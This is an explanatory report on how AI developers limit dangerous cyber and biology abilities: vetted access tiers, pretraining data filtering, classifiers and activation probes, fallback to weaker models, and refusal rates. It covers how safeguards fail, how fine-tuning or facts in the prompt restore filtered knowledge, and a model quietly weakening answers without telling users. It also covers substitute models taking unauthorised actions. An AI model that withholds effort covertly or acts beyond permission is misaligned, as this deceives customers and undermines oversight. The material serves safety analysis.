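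Anthropic worked with the US government to develop a separate Life Sciences Verification Program for biologists. It gives them a Mythos model with safeguards designed for professional research and leaves the other restrictions in place. Anthropic had enrolled its first participants by August 2026, and researchers can now apply.

Much ordinary defensive work no longer requires vetting, because since Fable 5.1 any customer has been able to use Fable to find software flaws, though not to write attacks.

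### OpenAI's Trusted Access and Daybreak

OpenAI began its Trusted Access for Cyber programme in February 2026 and had three levels of access by May. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) describes the levels and gives an example in which a user asks for a demonstration attack on a publicly known flaw. The ordinary GPT-5.5 declines and offers ways to detect the flaw, while GPT-5.5 with trusted access writes the demonstration. When the user asks to try it on a live website, the trusted version also declines, but GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI reserves for more specialised work, goes ahead.

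OpenAI trained GPT-5.5-Cyber mainly to refuse fewer requests, and did not expect it to be much more capable than GPT-5.5. Its users gained permission to use abilities that GPT-5.5 already had.

The programme is now called Daybreak and has two tiers, Blue and Red. OpenAI requires individual applicants to have a paid plan, pass an identity check and log in with a physical security key, a small device that proves the user is present. People under 18 can't join, and people in some regions can't apply. Anyone who turns off the required account security can lose access and has to apply again.

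Blue reduces refusals on GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not on Astra. Users need Red for Astra, and the rules, which OpenAI last updated in mid-November, make no separate provision for GPT-6.2 Astra. In September, OpenAI planned to start with a small group of testers and then extend Astra's advanced cybersecurity abilities to Blue users, but it was still working on this in November. Red keeps some safeguards, so an approved user may still have a request blocked or answered by a weaker model.

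OpenAI's *Trusted access for biology research* asks applicants to prove their identity, affiliation and authority to apply on their organisation's behalf. Their research purpose also has to fit the institution's mission. This lets OpenAI judge more than the request itself, but it favours scientists whose institutions are easy to recognise.

### Who gets in

A common complaint about vetting is that it favours large organisations and American ones. Glasswing's best-known early partners were among the richest companies in the world. Anthropic at first gave only a set of US organisations access to Mythos 5.1, released in September, and US export controls had interrupted access to Mythos 5 in June. A small security firm in Kenya may do excellent work but lack the certificates that make an application easy to approve.

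Part of the reply is that protecting a few big companies also protects their customers. If Microsoft repairs a flaw in Windows, a school in Nairobi benefits without applying for access. But the school's bank probably also runs custom software, which Microsoft won't check. The newer tiers answer this complaint better, because they admit individuals and aim to decide within two days. But two American companies and, for the most sensitive work, the US government can still refuse access.

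Some defenders object that restriction slows them down while criminals carry on as before. "Attackers have never waited for permission to use powerful AI," Mark Lambert of the security company ArmorCode told SecurityBrief. Lambert has an interest in the matter because his company sells tools for managing software flaws, but OpenAI concedes part of the objection. It expected Astra's safeguards to cause more friction at launch than it ultimately wanted, and warned that they might block legitimate work, including some with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. Anthropic's reviews for Red Team Access are currently taking longer than their two-week target because of high demand, so a company under attack could wait more than two weeks for access.

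The companies have responded mainly by narrowing the limits. Anthropic estimates that the safeguards on Fable 5.1 interrupt programmers about 60% less often per session than those on Fable 5 did. Lambert himself welcomed the Cyber Verification Program, which he said would let his staff reason about attacks as deeply as an adversary. Complaints like his are a good reason to vet people faster and loosen limits that catch harmless work, but a weaker reason to drop vetting, since that would also give the stronger model to attackers who don't have it yet.

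Identity checks can also fail. VKTR, a technology news site, ran a headline saying that an unauthorised group had reportedly gained access to Anthropic's "most dangerous AI" days after its launch. OpenAI had to remove some people from Daybreak Blue and ask them to reapply after it discovered an error in its verification process. Anthropic relies on organisations' own attestations for much of the security it requires. Even a check that correctly identifies someone can't establish what they intend, so a qualified tester with a clean record could still misuse the model.

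Even imperfect vetting helps. It removes anonymity, which probably deters many criminals, and monitoring gives the company a chance to notice someone who slips through. The caps of 75 and 25 users also limit how many accounts a thief could target in any one organisation. These measures work best against harm that takes many attempts, and less well when a single successful session is enough, because the user already has the answer before anyone reviews the records.

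The hardest objection to answer is that if another company offers the same ability without limits, or publishes a model that anyone can download, attackers will use that one, and Anthropic's limits will mostly inconvenience its own customers. GPT-2's replication shows how this can happen. When OpenAI launched Trusted Access, it wrote that many models with strong cybersecurity skills would soon be widely available, including open-weight ones, and it treated this as a reason to get its own models to defenders quickly.

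That answer makes sense for cybersecurity, where even a short lead gives defenders time to make repairs. But it justifies a limit only while the lead lasts. Once attackers can get equal help elsewhere, unlocking Fable gives them almost no extra help, so keeping the limit has little benefit to outweigh its drawbacks. A temporary lead is more worrying in biology, where defenders can do less with the time.

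### The open-weight paradox

Gomes (2026) argues more broadly in *The Open-Weight Paradox* that when governments or companies restrict access to AI without offering a supervised alternative, they move the risk elsewhere instead of reducing it. People turn to unapproved tools, providers outside Western rules, or models on their own machines, where nobody can see what they are doing. A restriction meant to make AI safer can therefore leave the authorities knowing less about how people use it.

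Gomes supports this with evidence that people get round restrictions. In a 2025 survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% said their organisations suspected or had evidence that employees were using prohibited public AI tools. US prosecutors broke up a network that had smuggled at least $160 million worth of advanced AI chips past export controls in about seven months.

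Gomes also thinks restriction is unfair to poorer countries. He cites research that found public cloud data centres in only 39 countries, 30 of which offered the kind of chips AI needs. Most countries can't train a leading model themselves, so downloading one is among their few ways to get AI they control. If open-weight models become harder to obtain, these countries will depend more on foreign companies, which can change their terms or withdraw access.

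Gomes's evidence shows that some people evade restrictions, but not that evasion cancels out the benefit. An employee may use a banned chatbot to write a report, but that doesn't mean an attacker can find an equally good substitute for Mythos. If the substitutes are worse, driving attackers towards them still reduces the harm they can do. Gomes is also writing mainly about restrictions on downloadable models, whereas Anthropic has never published Mythos's weights and is deciding only what to offer through its own service.

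Part of Gomes's argument supports trusted access. He expects restriction to work better alongside governed alternatives, such as monitored cloud services with subsidised access, because more people would then stay where someone can supervise them. The verification programmes are such alternatives for those who can get into them. By his reasoning, rejecting a legitimate applicant not only harms the applicant but can also reduce safety, because that person may go to a provider that keeps no records.

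Gomes would rather let people download models and put the safeguards in the hardware. Chips would verify what was running on them, and an international body, somewhat like the one that inspects nuclear facilities, would oversee the system. This would preserve some control after a developer released the weights. But he acknowledges that older chips would remain in use during the transition, and that verification on this scale raises problems for civil liberties. He also accepts that openness gives poorer countries some independence but lets other people strip out a model's safeguards.

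## Can a dangerous ability be left out of a model in training?

A developer can keep specific dangerous knowledge out of a model, and restoring it takes substantial effort. Skills are much harder to keep out. Anthropic didn't train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks, but the model still learned to write working attacks on parts of web browsers, probably because such attacks mostly require good programming.

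A jailbreak can't release an ability that is truly absent, so leaving one out would be especially useful for open-weight models.

### Filtering, skipping practice and training down

One method is to remove documents on the unwanted subject from the pretraining data, the large collection of text a model is first trained on. This filtering is cheap, but the developer has to decide what to remove before the most expensive stage of training and can't easily reverse the decision afterwards. Filters also remove harmless documents that resemble the dangerous ones, so filtering out material on weaponising viruses may make the model worse at answering questions about vaccines.

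Developers can also leave out practice in the dangerous skill. After pretraining, they have a model attempt tasks such as repairing a program or solving a maths problem. Software marks each attempt, and further training strengthens whatever led to the good ones. A developer that doesn't want its model to be good at breaking into computers can skip hacking exercises, which also saves some computing. But customers who wanted the skill for defence lose it too, and the model keeps whatever it learned about hacking during pretraining.

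The third method is to reduce an ability the model already has, through unlearning or a similar technique. A developer can try this on a finished model, which is much cheaper than starting again. But *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes existing unlearning methods as vulnerable to attack and prone to major side effects. The paper tests filtering instead.

### The *Deep Ignorance* experiment

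O'Brien and colleagues, who work mainly at the research group EleutherAI and the UK AI Security Institute, trained several models from scratch, some with documents related to biological weapons and some without. All the models had the same design, with 6.9 billion weights, and trained on 550 billion tokens, so the missing documents are the likely cause of any difference between the filtered and unfiltered models.

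The filter worked in two stages. The researchers had another AI model draw up a list of technical terms from 24,453 documents on worrying areas of biology. A simple program then kept every training document that contained fewer than two of those terms, which was more than 90% of the collection. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled examples, checked the rest to identify what to remove. It might keep, for example, a news story about a hospital infection that contained two of the terms. Running the classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model.

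The team also tried a cruder version that filtered out every document the word list flagged. This removed 8.42% of the documents in the main round of pretraining and 9.36% in a shorter final round, which used more specialised text. Adding the classifier to the final round cut removals to 4.96%, because it classed almost half of the flagged documents as acceptable.

To find out what the models knew, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a set of multiple-choice questions about biology that is close to weapons work but fairly harmless in itself. Someone who always picks the longest of the four answers gets 46% right, so the researchers dropped every question that three other models could answer from the answer choices alone, which left 868. They also made a harder test of 1,076 questions in which a model had to judge each answer separately, so it couldn't compare the options.

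On the harder test, the filtered models did no better than chance. On the multiple-choice test, they scored below the unfiltered model but above models treated with circuit breaking, a method applied after pretraining that scrambles how a model processes dangerous material. Filtering did not appear to reduce ability outside biology, on tests covering 53 school and university subjects, common sense and reading comprehension. The researchers acknowledge that removing so much text may have had effects that standard tests don't detect.

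They then tried to restore the knowledge by fine-tuning the models on 305 million tokens of text about the missing subject. This took about 10,000 steps, where a step is one round of small adjustments to the weights. The filtered models substantially resisted this throughout, whereas safeguards added after pretraining had typically failed within several hundred steps or fewer. Even fine-tuning on harmless Wikipedia articles quickly undid circuit breaking, because the knowledge was still in the weights, but it restored none of the knowledge in the filtered models.

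This is much better than earlier defences, but O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps isn't a lot. Their attack took 17 hours on two high-end chips, and anyone equipped to run 100 steps can probably run thousands more. They think the larger obstacle would be finding training data. The WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and an attacker who wanted truly dangerous material might need experts who are harder to find. That could stop an amateur working alone but is less likely to stop a government.

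### Putting the missing facts in the prompt

Filtering failed completely in one test. An AI model wrote a question about each of 1,000 biology papers, working from the paper's summary. The questions were meant to be hard for anyone but an expert, and easy for anyone who had the summary. When the prompt included the summary, the filtered models answered about as well as unfiltered models would be expected to, because they could still read and use facts they hadn't learned in training.

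Circuit breaking did better here because it interferes with how a model handles the subject, even when the prompt contains the answer. Combining it with filtering therefore protected against more kinds of attack, but no combination stopped an attacker who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the text.

A model trained on data filtered to remove dangerous facts may still find them with a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues note that a person could use the same tool, so the model adds little. That seems right for an expert, but a beginner may be able to find a paper without understanding it, and then the model's explanation could provide most of the uplift. Filtering should therefore help most with knowledge that is hard to find, and least with knowledge that is public but hard to understand.

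The team tried to strengthen the filter by training the models on false documents about the subject. This didn't work, and it often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because the documents familiarised them with biological language and helped them guess.

Filtering also does little to change a model's willingness to do harm. When other researchers removed toxic and harmful text from training data, the resulting models were sometimes easier to jailbreak than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that a model needs precise facts to answer a question about virology, and that those facts come from a small number of documents. A model needs no such facts to be rude or to obey a bad request, so removing examples of that behavior doesn't leave the same kind of gap.

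The models in the experiment were small and weak by current standards. They answered test questions but weren't trained to hold a conversation or work as agents. A larger model might learn more from the few dangerous documents that slip through a filter, or work out missing facts from ordinary textbooks. By August 2025, several leading developers had said they filtered their pretraining data, but according to O'Brien and colleagues, none gave precise details of what they removed or how they checked the result.

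### Opus without cybersecurity training

Anthropic has tried the other two methods in its products. It is hard to tell how well its experiments in reducing Opus 4.7's cybersecurity abilities during training worked. Anthropic later described Opus 4.7 as better at cybersecurity than Sonnet 5 and much less capable than Mythos 5. But Mythos 5 is a stronger model in general, so Opus 4.7 would probably have trailed it even without the experiments.

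Anthropic left out the practice for the next two Opus models, 4.8 and 5. Its *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5, which describes the model's abilities and risks, gives detailed results from several tests. The company ran them with the safeguards off, so the scores reflect what the model itself could do.

In OSS-Fuzz, a model gets about 830 starting points in 228 open-source projects, with no hint about where a flaw might be. It has to find a flaw in fully updated software and then build an attack that uses it. The lowest score above zero is for crashing the program in a way that attackers can sometimes use, and the top score is for taking control of what the program does.

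ExploitBench gives the model 41 known flaws in V8, the part of the Chrome browser that runs code from web pages, so the model doesn't have to find them. It measures how many of 16 stages towards a complete attack the model reaches. In a third test, the model starts with crashes in an old version of Firefox and has to produce a working attack. This test leaves out some of the protections that surround the real browser.

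| | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **OSS-Fuzz: targets with at least a crash** | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| **OSS-Fuzz: complete attacks** | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| **ExploitBench: share of stages reached** | 40% | 70% | 78% |
| **ExploitBench: complete attacks** | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| **Firefox: complete attacks in 250 attempts** | 22 | 131 | 221 |

In tests of exploiting flaws, Opus 5 completed 31% as many attacks as Mythos 5 on OSS-Fuzz, 59% as many on Firefox and 75% as many on ExploitBench. The gap was widest on OSS-Fuzz, where the model had the least help, but the counts there are so small that a few lucky attempts would change the result.

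Anthropic's Opus 4.8, released on 28 May 2026, produced 2 complete attacks on ExploitBench. Opus 5, released eight weeks later on 24 July, produced 99 without any deliberate cybersecurity training. The lack of that training may have kept Opus 5 behind Mythos 5, but it didn't prevent a large improvement over Opus 4.8.

The UK AI Security Institute found an even smaller gap between Opus 5 and Mythos 5. It tested early versions of Opus 5 on simulated company networks, where the model had to move between computers to reach a goal such as stealing data. Opus 5 completed one simulation in eight out of ten attempts, a rate comparable to Mythos 5's. In a harder simulation with basic defences, it got one step further than any earlier model, but completed fewer steps on average than Mythos 5. The institute judged the two models similarly capable of attacking small, poorly protected company networks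 once they had a way in.

These networks had outdated software, careless settings and reused passwords, as many real ones do. A persistent attacker can get far into a network by exploiting weaknesses like those and may never have to write a difficult new attack, in which case Opus 5's main shortcoming would hardly matter. But nobody was defending the networks during the tests, so the results don't show how either model would do against an alert security team.

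SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic presents the gap in exploitation as deliberate, and the blogger thezvi, in *Claude Opus 5*, also attributes part of the gap to the avoided training. This is plausible, but the tests can't show how large that part is. To measure it, Anthropic would have to compare Opus 5 with a model that had the same training plus the missing cybersecurity practice. Mythos 5 doesn't provide that comparison because it is a different and more expensive model.

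### Why general training brings the ability back

Someone who attacks a program has to read unfamiliar code, guess what it does with unexpected input, write a small program to test that guess, and try again when it fails. Programmers do all of this when they repair software, so a developer that trains a model on these tasks thousands of times to make it good at repairs will also make it better at attacks.

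Training a model only on ordinary software can make it much better at carrying out attacks. As a rough example, suppose an attack takes nine steps of ordinary programming and one specialised technique. A model that gets each ordinary step right 70% of the time and the technique right 50% of the time will complete the attack in about 2% of attempts (0.7⁹ × 0.5). If the developer then trains it on ordinary software until it gets each of the nine steps right 90% of the time, but teaches it nothing about the technique, it will complete the attack in about 19% of attempts. If it also learned to get the technique right 90% of the time, it would succeed in about 35%.

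In this example, leaving out the practice almost halves the success rate, but the model is still more than nine times as successful as before. Real attacks don't divide so neatly into steps, and a model can retry a step that fails. Even so, the results for Opus 4.8, Opus 5 and Mythos 5 follow a similar pattern.

Anthropic also didn't optimise Sonnet 5 for cybersecurity, and thinks that whatever skill it has came from its general abilities. Sonnet 5 completed no attacks on ExploitBench, so Anthropic's three models without targeted training completed 0, 2 and 99 attacks. The models differ in other ways too, but general ability is the obvious explanation for the gap.

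The UK AI Security Institute found that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 performed about as well as Mythos Preview in its cybersecurity tests. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, the institute thinks cybersecurity abilities are increasingly emerging across the industry as a by-product of improvements in areas like programming and working independently.

Specific facts are different because a model usually can't derive them from other things it knows. Practice at programming won't reveal which mutation a laboratory found in a particular virus. If the answer appears in only a few dozen papers and the filter catches them all, the model has nowhere else to learn it. This reasoning goes beyond what O'Brien and colleagues found, since they tested factual knowledge and never tried to filter out a skill like hacking. But it would explain why their models still lacked the filtered knowledge while Opus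 5 improved.

Dangerous work in biology takes skills as well as facts. A model can learn from harmless research how to plan an experiment and work out why it failed. Protein design is another such skill, and medicine needs it. Filtering the training data could keep the results of particular dangerous experiments out of a model and still leave it able to help someone who already has those results.

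### How long the benefit lasted

These results support the pessimistic view that leaving practice out of training only delays an ability until the developer's next model or the one after. The delay may still be useful, because it helped Anthropic give Opus 5 lighter safeguards that interrupt customers far less often than Fable 5's. Anyone who got past those safeguards would also get a model that was worse than Mythos 5 at writing attacks.

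The missing practice probably doesn't explain the whole drop in interruptions. When Anthropic released Opus 5, it also began letting any customer look for flaws in source code, the readable form in which programmers write software, which Fable 5 had blocked. Anthropic reported that Opus 5's classifiers still caught nearly as many harmful requests as Fable 5's did, which means much of the drop came from blocking fewer harmless ones.

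Fable 5.1 shows that a company can do some of this without a weaker model. In September, Anthropic described Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 as having the strongest cybersecurity abilities of any model it had released. Yet Fable 5.1 interrupted programmers much less often than Fable 5, so better rules and classifiers evidently account for much of the improvement.

On 22 September, Anthropic released Opus 5.5. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports that it matched or beat Mythos 5.1 on every cybersecurity test in the document, so Opus was no longer the weaker line. The scores are further evidence that general training brings the ability back, but only if Anthropic had again left out cybersecurity practice.

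Anthropic kept the same rules for Opus 5.5 but temporarily set its classifiers to block more requests that are probably harmless in order to miss fewer harmful ones. *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), which Anthropic published two weeks later, describes the safeguards on the company's generally available models, including Opus 5.5, as conservative ones that "block most cyber work". Customers who always use the newest Opus had been under lighter restrictions for about two months.

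A two-month head start is useful in cybersecurity. A short delay helps less in biology, but a dangerous biological ability left out of a model is likely to stay out longer, because more of the danger lies in specific facts. The case for filtering pretraining data is therefore strongest for biological knowledge, particularly in open-weight models.

Leaving an ability out in training is awkward for a company that wants to sell two versions of one model, because neither version will have it. If Anthropic had left cybersecurity out of the weights that Fable 5 and Mythos 5 share, the defenders in Project Glasswing would also have had a model without that ability, unless the company had paid to train a second one.

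O'Brien and colleagues suggest a way round this for factual knowledge. A company could train a single model without the dangerous facts and connect it to a database of them only for trusted users. The model's ability to use facts in its prompt is a weakness when anyone can supply them, but here it would let the company decide who gets the dangerous information. A database is less likely to make up for missing practice, so for a skill like hacking, the company would still need to train the ability into the model and control access to it.

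## How does a hosted service hold back a model that still has the ability?

The company checks requests as they come in and refuses the suspicious ones or passes them to a weaker model. Dangerous requests are rare and often look like ordinary work, so nearly all the users these checks interrupt are harmless. Anthropic has reduced the interruptions considerably since it launched Fable 5. It also tried weakening some answers without telling the customer, but stopped within days.

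### One request, from prompt to answer

Suppose a programmer gives Fable 5 the code for her company's login page. She asks it to find any flaw that would let a stranger in and to write a working attack that proves the flaw is real.

As Fable 5 processes her request, its layers produce long lists of intermediate numbers, called activations. Anthropic runs a small detector, called a probe, on these numbers to recognise patterns that go with suspicious cybersecurity work. The probe screens all traffic, and it adds little computation because the model has to produce the activations anyway. When the probe flags a conversation, the system sends it to the classifier, which is itself a language model, and combines the two results to decide whether to block. The classifier checks only flagged conversations because running a second language model over every conversation would be slow and expensive.

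Anthropic trained the classifier on examples of harmful exchanges, which it varied to imitate the jailbreaks that worried it most. It then added attacks devised by its own automated testers. It gave the most weight to long tasks, in which the model works as an agent, because widespread abuse would depend on them.

The check continues throughout a session, so a block can come partway through a task. When Anthropic ran Fable 5 on ExploitBench, the test of attacks on Chrome's code engine, the safeguards flagged 407 of 410 attempts, after an average of 27 turns. Even so, Anthropic reported that Fable made no progress on its cybersecurity tests with the blocks switched on.

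The programmer sees different results depending on how she reaches the model. In Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers her and she sees a notice about the switch. If her own software sends the request through the API, the interface that programs use, the request is blocked by default, and she gets only a reason for the refusal and its category. Developers can choose automatic fallback instead, and the response then records that another model produced it.

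After a switch, the weaker model may have to finish the job. In Anthropic's runs of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a programming test, 20.9% of Fable's attempts set off the safeguards, and Opus 4.8 finished them. Fable scored 84.3%, compared with 88% for Mythos 5 and 82.7% for Opus 4.8 working alone. If the other attempts were unaffected, the interrupted ones lost about 18 points on average, more than three times the overall gap between Mythos and Opus. Some of that may be chance. The stronger model may also help most on tasks that touch on security, and changing models partway through a job may itself lower the score.

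### Four categories and a safety margin

Anthropic sorts cybersecurity requests into four categories, according to how much they offer attackers and how much they offer defenders.

| Category | Examples | Fable 5's intended response |
|---|---|---|
| **Prohibited use** | Ransomware, sabotage of power or water systems, smuggling out stolen data | Block |
| **High-risk dual use** | Break-in tests, writing attacks, finding flaws that other widely available models can't find | Block, until Anthropic can better identify legitimate users |
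| **Low-risk dual use** | Scanning public systems, finding flaws that other tools can find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as a precaution |
| **Benign use** | Debugging, writing secure code, repairing known flaws, studying malicious software | Allow, with some mistaken blocks |

The programmer's request for a working attack is high-risk dual use. Security testers do this work every day, and whether it is a crime depends on who does it and with whose permission. The classifier can't determine from her request whether she is authorized, so Fable 5 blocks such requests for everybody, and people who need this help have to apply for trusted access.

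Her request to look for flaws is harder to classify. Anthropic wanted to stop only searches for flaws that other widely available models would miss. But it is hard to know how difficult a flaw is to find before someone finds it, and the set of flaws those models would miss shrinks whenever a competitor releases a better one.

Anthropic lets any customer use Fable 5.1 to search source code for flaws but blocks searches of compiled programs, the machine-readable form in which companies ship software. Defenders usually have their own source code, while attackers often have only the compiled program. The rule still blocks some harmless research, but a classifier can distinguish source code from a compiled program much more easily than it can predict what a rival model might find.

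The safety margin is the band of probably harmless requests that a classifier blocks so that it misses fewer harmful ones. Suppose a classifier scores each request for danger from 0 to 100. Openly asking for an attack scores 80 and routine debugging scores 10, but a cleverly disguised attack scores only 40. If the company blocks everything above 70, the disguised attack gets through. Lowering the threshold to 30 stops the attack but also blocks every harmless request that scores between 30 and 70. Anthropic made the margin larger for Fable 5 than for its previous models, so a request had to look very clearly safe to get through.

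### Why the service falls back instead of refusing

Suppose a service handles a million sessions, of which 100 are malicious. Its classifier catches 99% of the malicious sessions and wrongly flags 4% of the others. These figures are invented.

| | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|
| **100 malicious sessions** | 99 | 1 |
| **999,900 harmless sessions** | 39,996 | 959,904 |

The classifier stops 99 malicious sessions and disturbs about 40,000 harmless ones, so only about one flagged session in 400 is malicious. The classifier is rarely wrong about any particular session, but only one session in 10,000 is malicious, so most of its flags fall on harmless ones. Catching the one malicious session it missed would not reduce the number of harmless sessions flagged. For half the flagged sessions to be malicious, the company would have to cut the share of harmless sessions it flags from 4% to about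 0.01%.

If the service refuses every flagged request, the 40,000 harmless users get nothing. If each then spends ten minutes finding help elsewhere, they lose about 6,700 hours in total. If a weaker model answers instead, and each user loses only a minute correcting a slightly worse answer, the total is about 670 hours. Anthropic gave essentially this reason at launch, writing that an answer from Opus was a far better experience than a refusal from Fable. Because each mistaken flag does less harm when a weaker model answers, a company can also tolerate more of them, which allows a wider safety margin than refusal would.

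The drawback is that the 99 malicious users get an answer too. Fallback is safe only if the weaker model adds little to what they could already do. A model can be weak enough in one subject but too strong in another. For Fable 5.1, Anthropic tested a system that sent flagged biology and AI research requests to Opus 5 but cybersecurity requests to the older Opus 4.8. Opus 5 would give most customers better answers than Opus 4.8, but it was also far better at writing attacks. Anthropic keeps older classifiers that block answers outright for some harmful uses of biology and chemistry.

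Switching to an older model can also make the service behave slightly worse. In Anthropic's automated tests of Fable 5.1, switching caused small declines on several measures of conduct because the substitute models were more likely to take actions they shouldn't. But when those models cooperated with a bad request, the help they could give was less dangerous.

### How often the safeguards interrupt people

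Anthropic admitted that Fable 5's safeguards were stricter than ideal at launch. Less than 5% of sessions triggered them, but that figure includes the blocks Anthropic intended, so it isn't an error rate. The rate also varies widely between customers. Someone planning a holiday would almost never see a fallback, while a security tester might see one in every session. On Terminal-Bench, a set of programming tasks that isn't mainly about security, the rate was about four times the average.

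Biologists were affected most, because Fable 5 at first sent almost every biology question to the weaker model. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the alternative was to delay the whole model by weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. On 7 August, the company released an update that reduced biology fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. It had rewritten the classifier's rules to describe in detail which harmless uses were exempt, asked experts inside and outside the company to comment, and retrained the classifier on new examples that followed the revised rules. Patients could now ask Fable about their lab results, and doctors could get more help with clinical questions.

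Drug researchers gained much less. Fable still passed on questions about virology, toxicology and the design of molecules, which Anthropic considers dual use. Anthropic gives the example of captopril, a blood pressure medicine that scientists developed by isolating the parts of a snake's venom that make blood pressure crash. A chemist doing similar work today might be harmless, but Anthropic wouldn't count blocking her request as a false positive, because it means to block such requests from everyone. It counts a blocked request as a false positive only if the request falls outside the forbidden subjects, so a better classifier can eliminate false positives and still block hers.

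Fable 5.1 followed in September, with roughly 60% fewer cybersecurity interruptions for some users. Axios also reported 85% fewer interventions on medical and biological questions. That figure probably refers to the August improvement, not a further cut, since Anthropic released Fable 5.1 with the same biology safeguards as Fable 5. Customers had been getting impatient with the interruptions. Joseph Perla, who founded a company that routes requests between AI models, told Axios that his users were looking to rely less on Claude, partly because of them.

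In the invented example, a 60% cut in wrongful flags would reduce the disturbed sessions from about 40,000 to 16,000, and an 85% cut would reduce them to 6,000. Even then, only about one flagged session in 60 would be malicious. Better classifiers make fallback less of a nuisance, but the service would still be far from justified in treating a flagged user as a likely criminal.

A company can reduce interruptions by moving the classifier's cut-off, but this would let more harmful requests through. Anthropic's evidence that it reduced interruptions without this effect is stronger for cybersecurity than for biology. On a test set of harmful cybersecurity requests, the share that Fable 5.1's classifiers caught was at the top of the scale. They also blocked far less purely defensive programming than Fable 5's classifiers, though more than Opus 5's. For biology, the August announcement gave the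 size of the drop in fallbacks but only a general assurance that the new classifier still caught dangerous requests.

The improvement hasn't been steady across models. Anthropic chose a wide margin for Fable 5.1 because it was better at cybersecurity, then set Opus 5.5's classifiers to block more than Opus 5's. Each missed attack is more dangerous when the model is more capable, so a company may widen the margin with a new release and narrow it again once its classifiers improve.

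### Refusals, stored traffic and accounts

Refusal training adds further protection. The substitute model, Opus 4.8, also has this training, so it may decline a request that falls back to it.

Extra layers help most when they fail on different requests. Suppose refusal training and the classifier each miss one harmful request in ten. If their failures are unrelated, only one request in 100 gets past both. If both miss the same disguised requests, one in ten still gets through, the same as with one layer. OpenAI trains its model's biology refusals separately from its classifiers to make their failures less alike, according to the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026).

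Some misuse isn't visible in any single request. OpenAI warns that a user can combine individually permissible steps, spread across several sessions or accounts, into something harmful. Anthropic stores traffic for 30 days, which lets reviewers look for such patterns and for harmless requests that the classifiers blocked by mistake. To protect customers, the company logs every time a person views the stored data. Later review can't take back an answer, but it can lead the company to close an account and provide new examples for training the next classifier.

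Services need to look at whole accounts as well as single sessions because attackers can try repeatedly. If a classifier misses 1% of malicious sessions at random, someone who opens 100 of them has a 63% chance of getting at least one past it. Looking at the whole account lets the service use those repeated attempts as evidence. Suppose one user in 10,000 is malicious, and the classifier has the same error rates as before. The chance that a user is malicious is about one in 400 after one flagged session, and about 60% after three in a row.

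But that calculation holds only if harmless users set off the classifier at random. Professional security testers set it off constantly because they ask for the same things as attackers. Account checks are therefore most likely to misjudge the defenders the companies want to help.

### OpenAI's routing and refusals

OpenAI was already using fallback four months before Fable 5. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.3‑Codex* (2026), published on 5 February, announced the first programming model that the company treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. *Cyber Safety*, also from OpenAI, describes how the company trained the model to refuse clearly malicious requests, such as stealing passwords, and used automated monitors to send other high-risk traffic to the less capable GPT-5.2.

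At first OpenAI mostly applied these checks to accounts rather than single requests. If a programmer's account looked suspicious, OpenAI could switch her to GPT-5.2 until she verified her identity through the Trusted Access programme. It planned to judge individual requests in most cases later, because it accepted that verification wouldn't suit everybody. A thread on its developer forum, *Introducing GPT-5.3-Codex*, quotes a warning that API customers could temporarily lose access to the model altogether. One participant complained that OpenAI was locking people out with "false triggers about cybersecurity".

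Some customers didn't know that another model was answering. On 12 February, a subscriber wrote in *Ask HN* (2026), a post on the technology forum Hacker News, that GPT-5.3-Codex had suddenly become slower and felt very different that afternoon. The subscriber turned on detailed logs and saw that the replies came from GPT-5.2. OpenAI had planned to notify users of the switch but hadn't yet added the notices everywhere. It added them first to a test version of its command-line tool and then to its other products.

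OpenAI relies more on the model's own refusals in GPT-6 Astra, which it released in September. According to eWeek's *GPT-6 Astra*, the standard version declines advanced cybersecurity tasks such as writing a demonstration attack. OpenAI also runs classifiers, and since GPT-5.6 these have included some that examine activations, as Anthropic's do.

OpenAI's tests on biology requests show the benefits and drawbacks of the stricter training. Scores range from 0 to 1, where higher is better, and measure the model alone, without its classifiers.

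| | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| **Handling severe requests safely** | 0.943 | 0.998 |
| **Handling dual-use requests safely** | 0.911 | 0.970 |
| **Not refusing harmless requests** | 0.989 | 0.978 |

These scores mean that unsafe answers to severe requests fell from 5.7% to 0.2%, while wrongful refusals doubled from 1.1% to 2.2%. OpenAI drew its test requests partly from attacks and invented examples, so the rates in ordinary use will differ. The base-rate problem applies here too, because harmless requests vastly outnumber severe ones. The extra wrongful refusals could therefore far outnumber the unsafe answers prevented.

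Astra's refusals also depend on the user. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes a stricter boundary that the company can switch on for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. The model then refuses most of the dual-use cybersecurity work it would normally do. Flagged users keep the strong model for everything else, so this is less restrictive than the early treatment of GPT-5.3-Codex users.

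OpenAI added another monitor to Astra that looks for unauthorised actions by the model itself, so it can interrupt a customer whose request was ordinary. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported that users of ChatGPT or Codex may be able to review a flagged action and continue, but that the task stops for API customers. Software running overnight has nobody there to review a flagged action.

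OpenAI's Daybreak rules still allow fallback. Both companies now use refusals, classifiers and rerouting together, and the customer's experience depends largely on which one acts first.

### The limit users couldn't see

Fable 5 notified users when its cybersecurity and biology safeguards took effect, but not when its original safeguard against helping rival AI developers did. It would keep answering requests for help with developing leading language models, but less effectively, according to a passage in its 319-page system card that the programmer and blogger Willison (2026) quoted on 10 June, the day after the launch. The limit covered work such as designing AI chips or building the systems that train a model across many machines.

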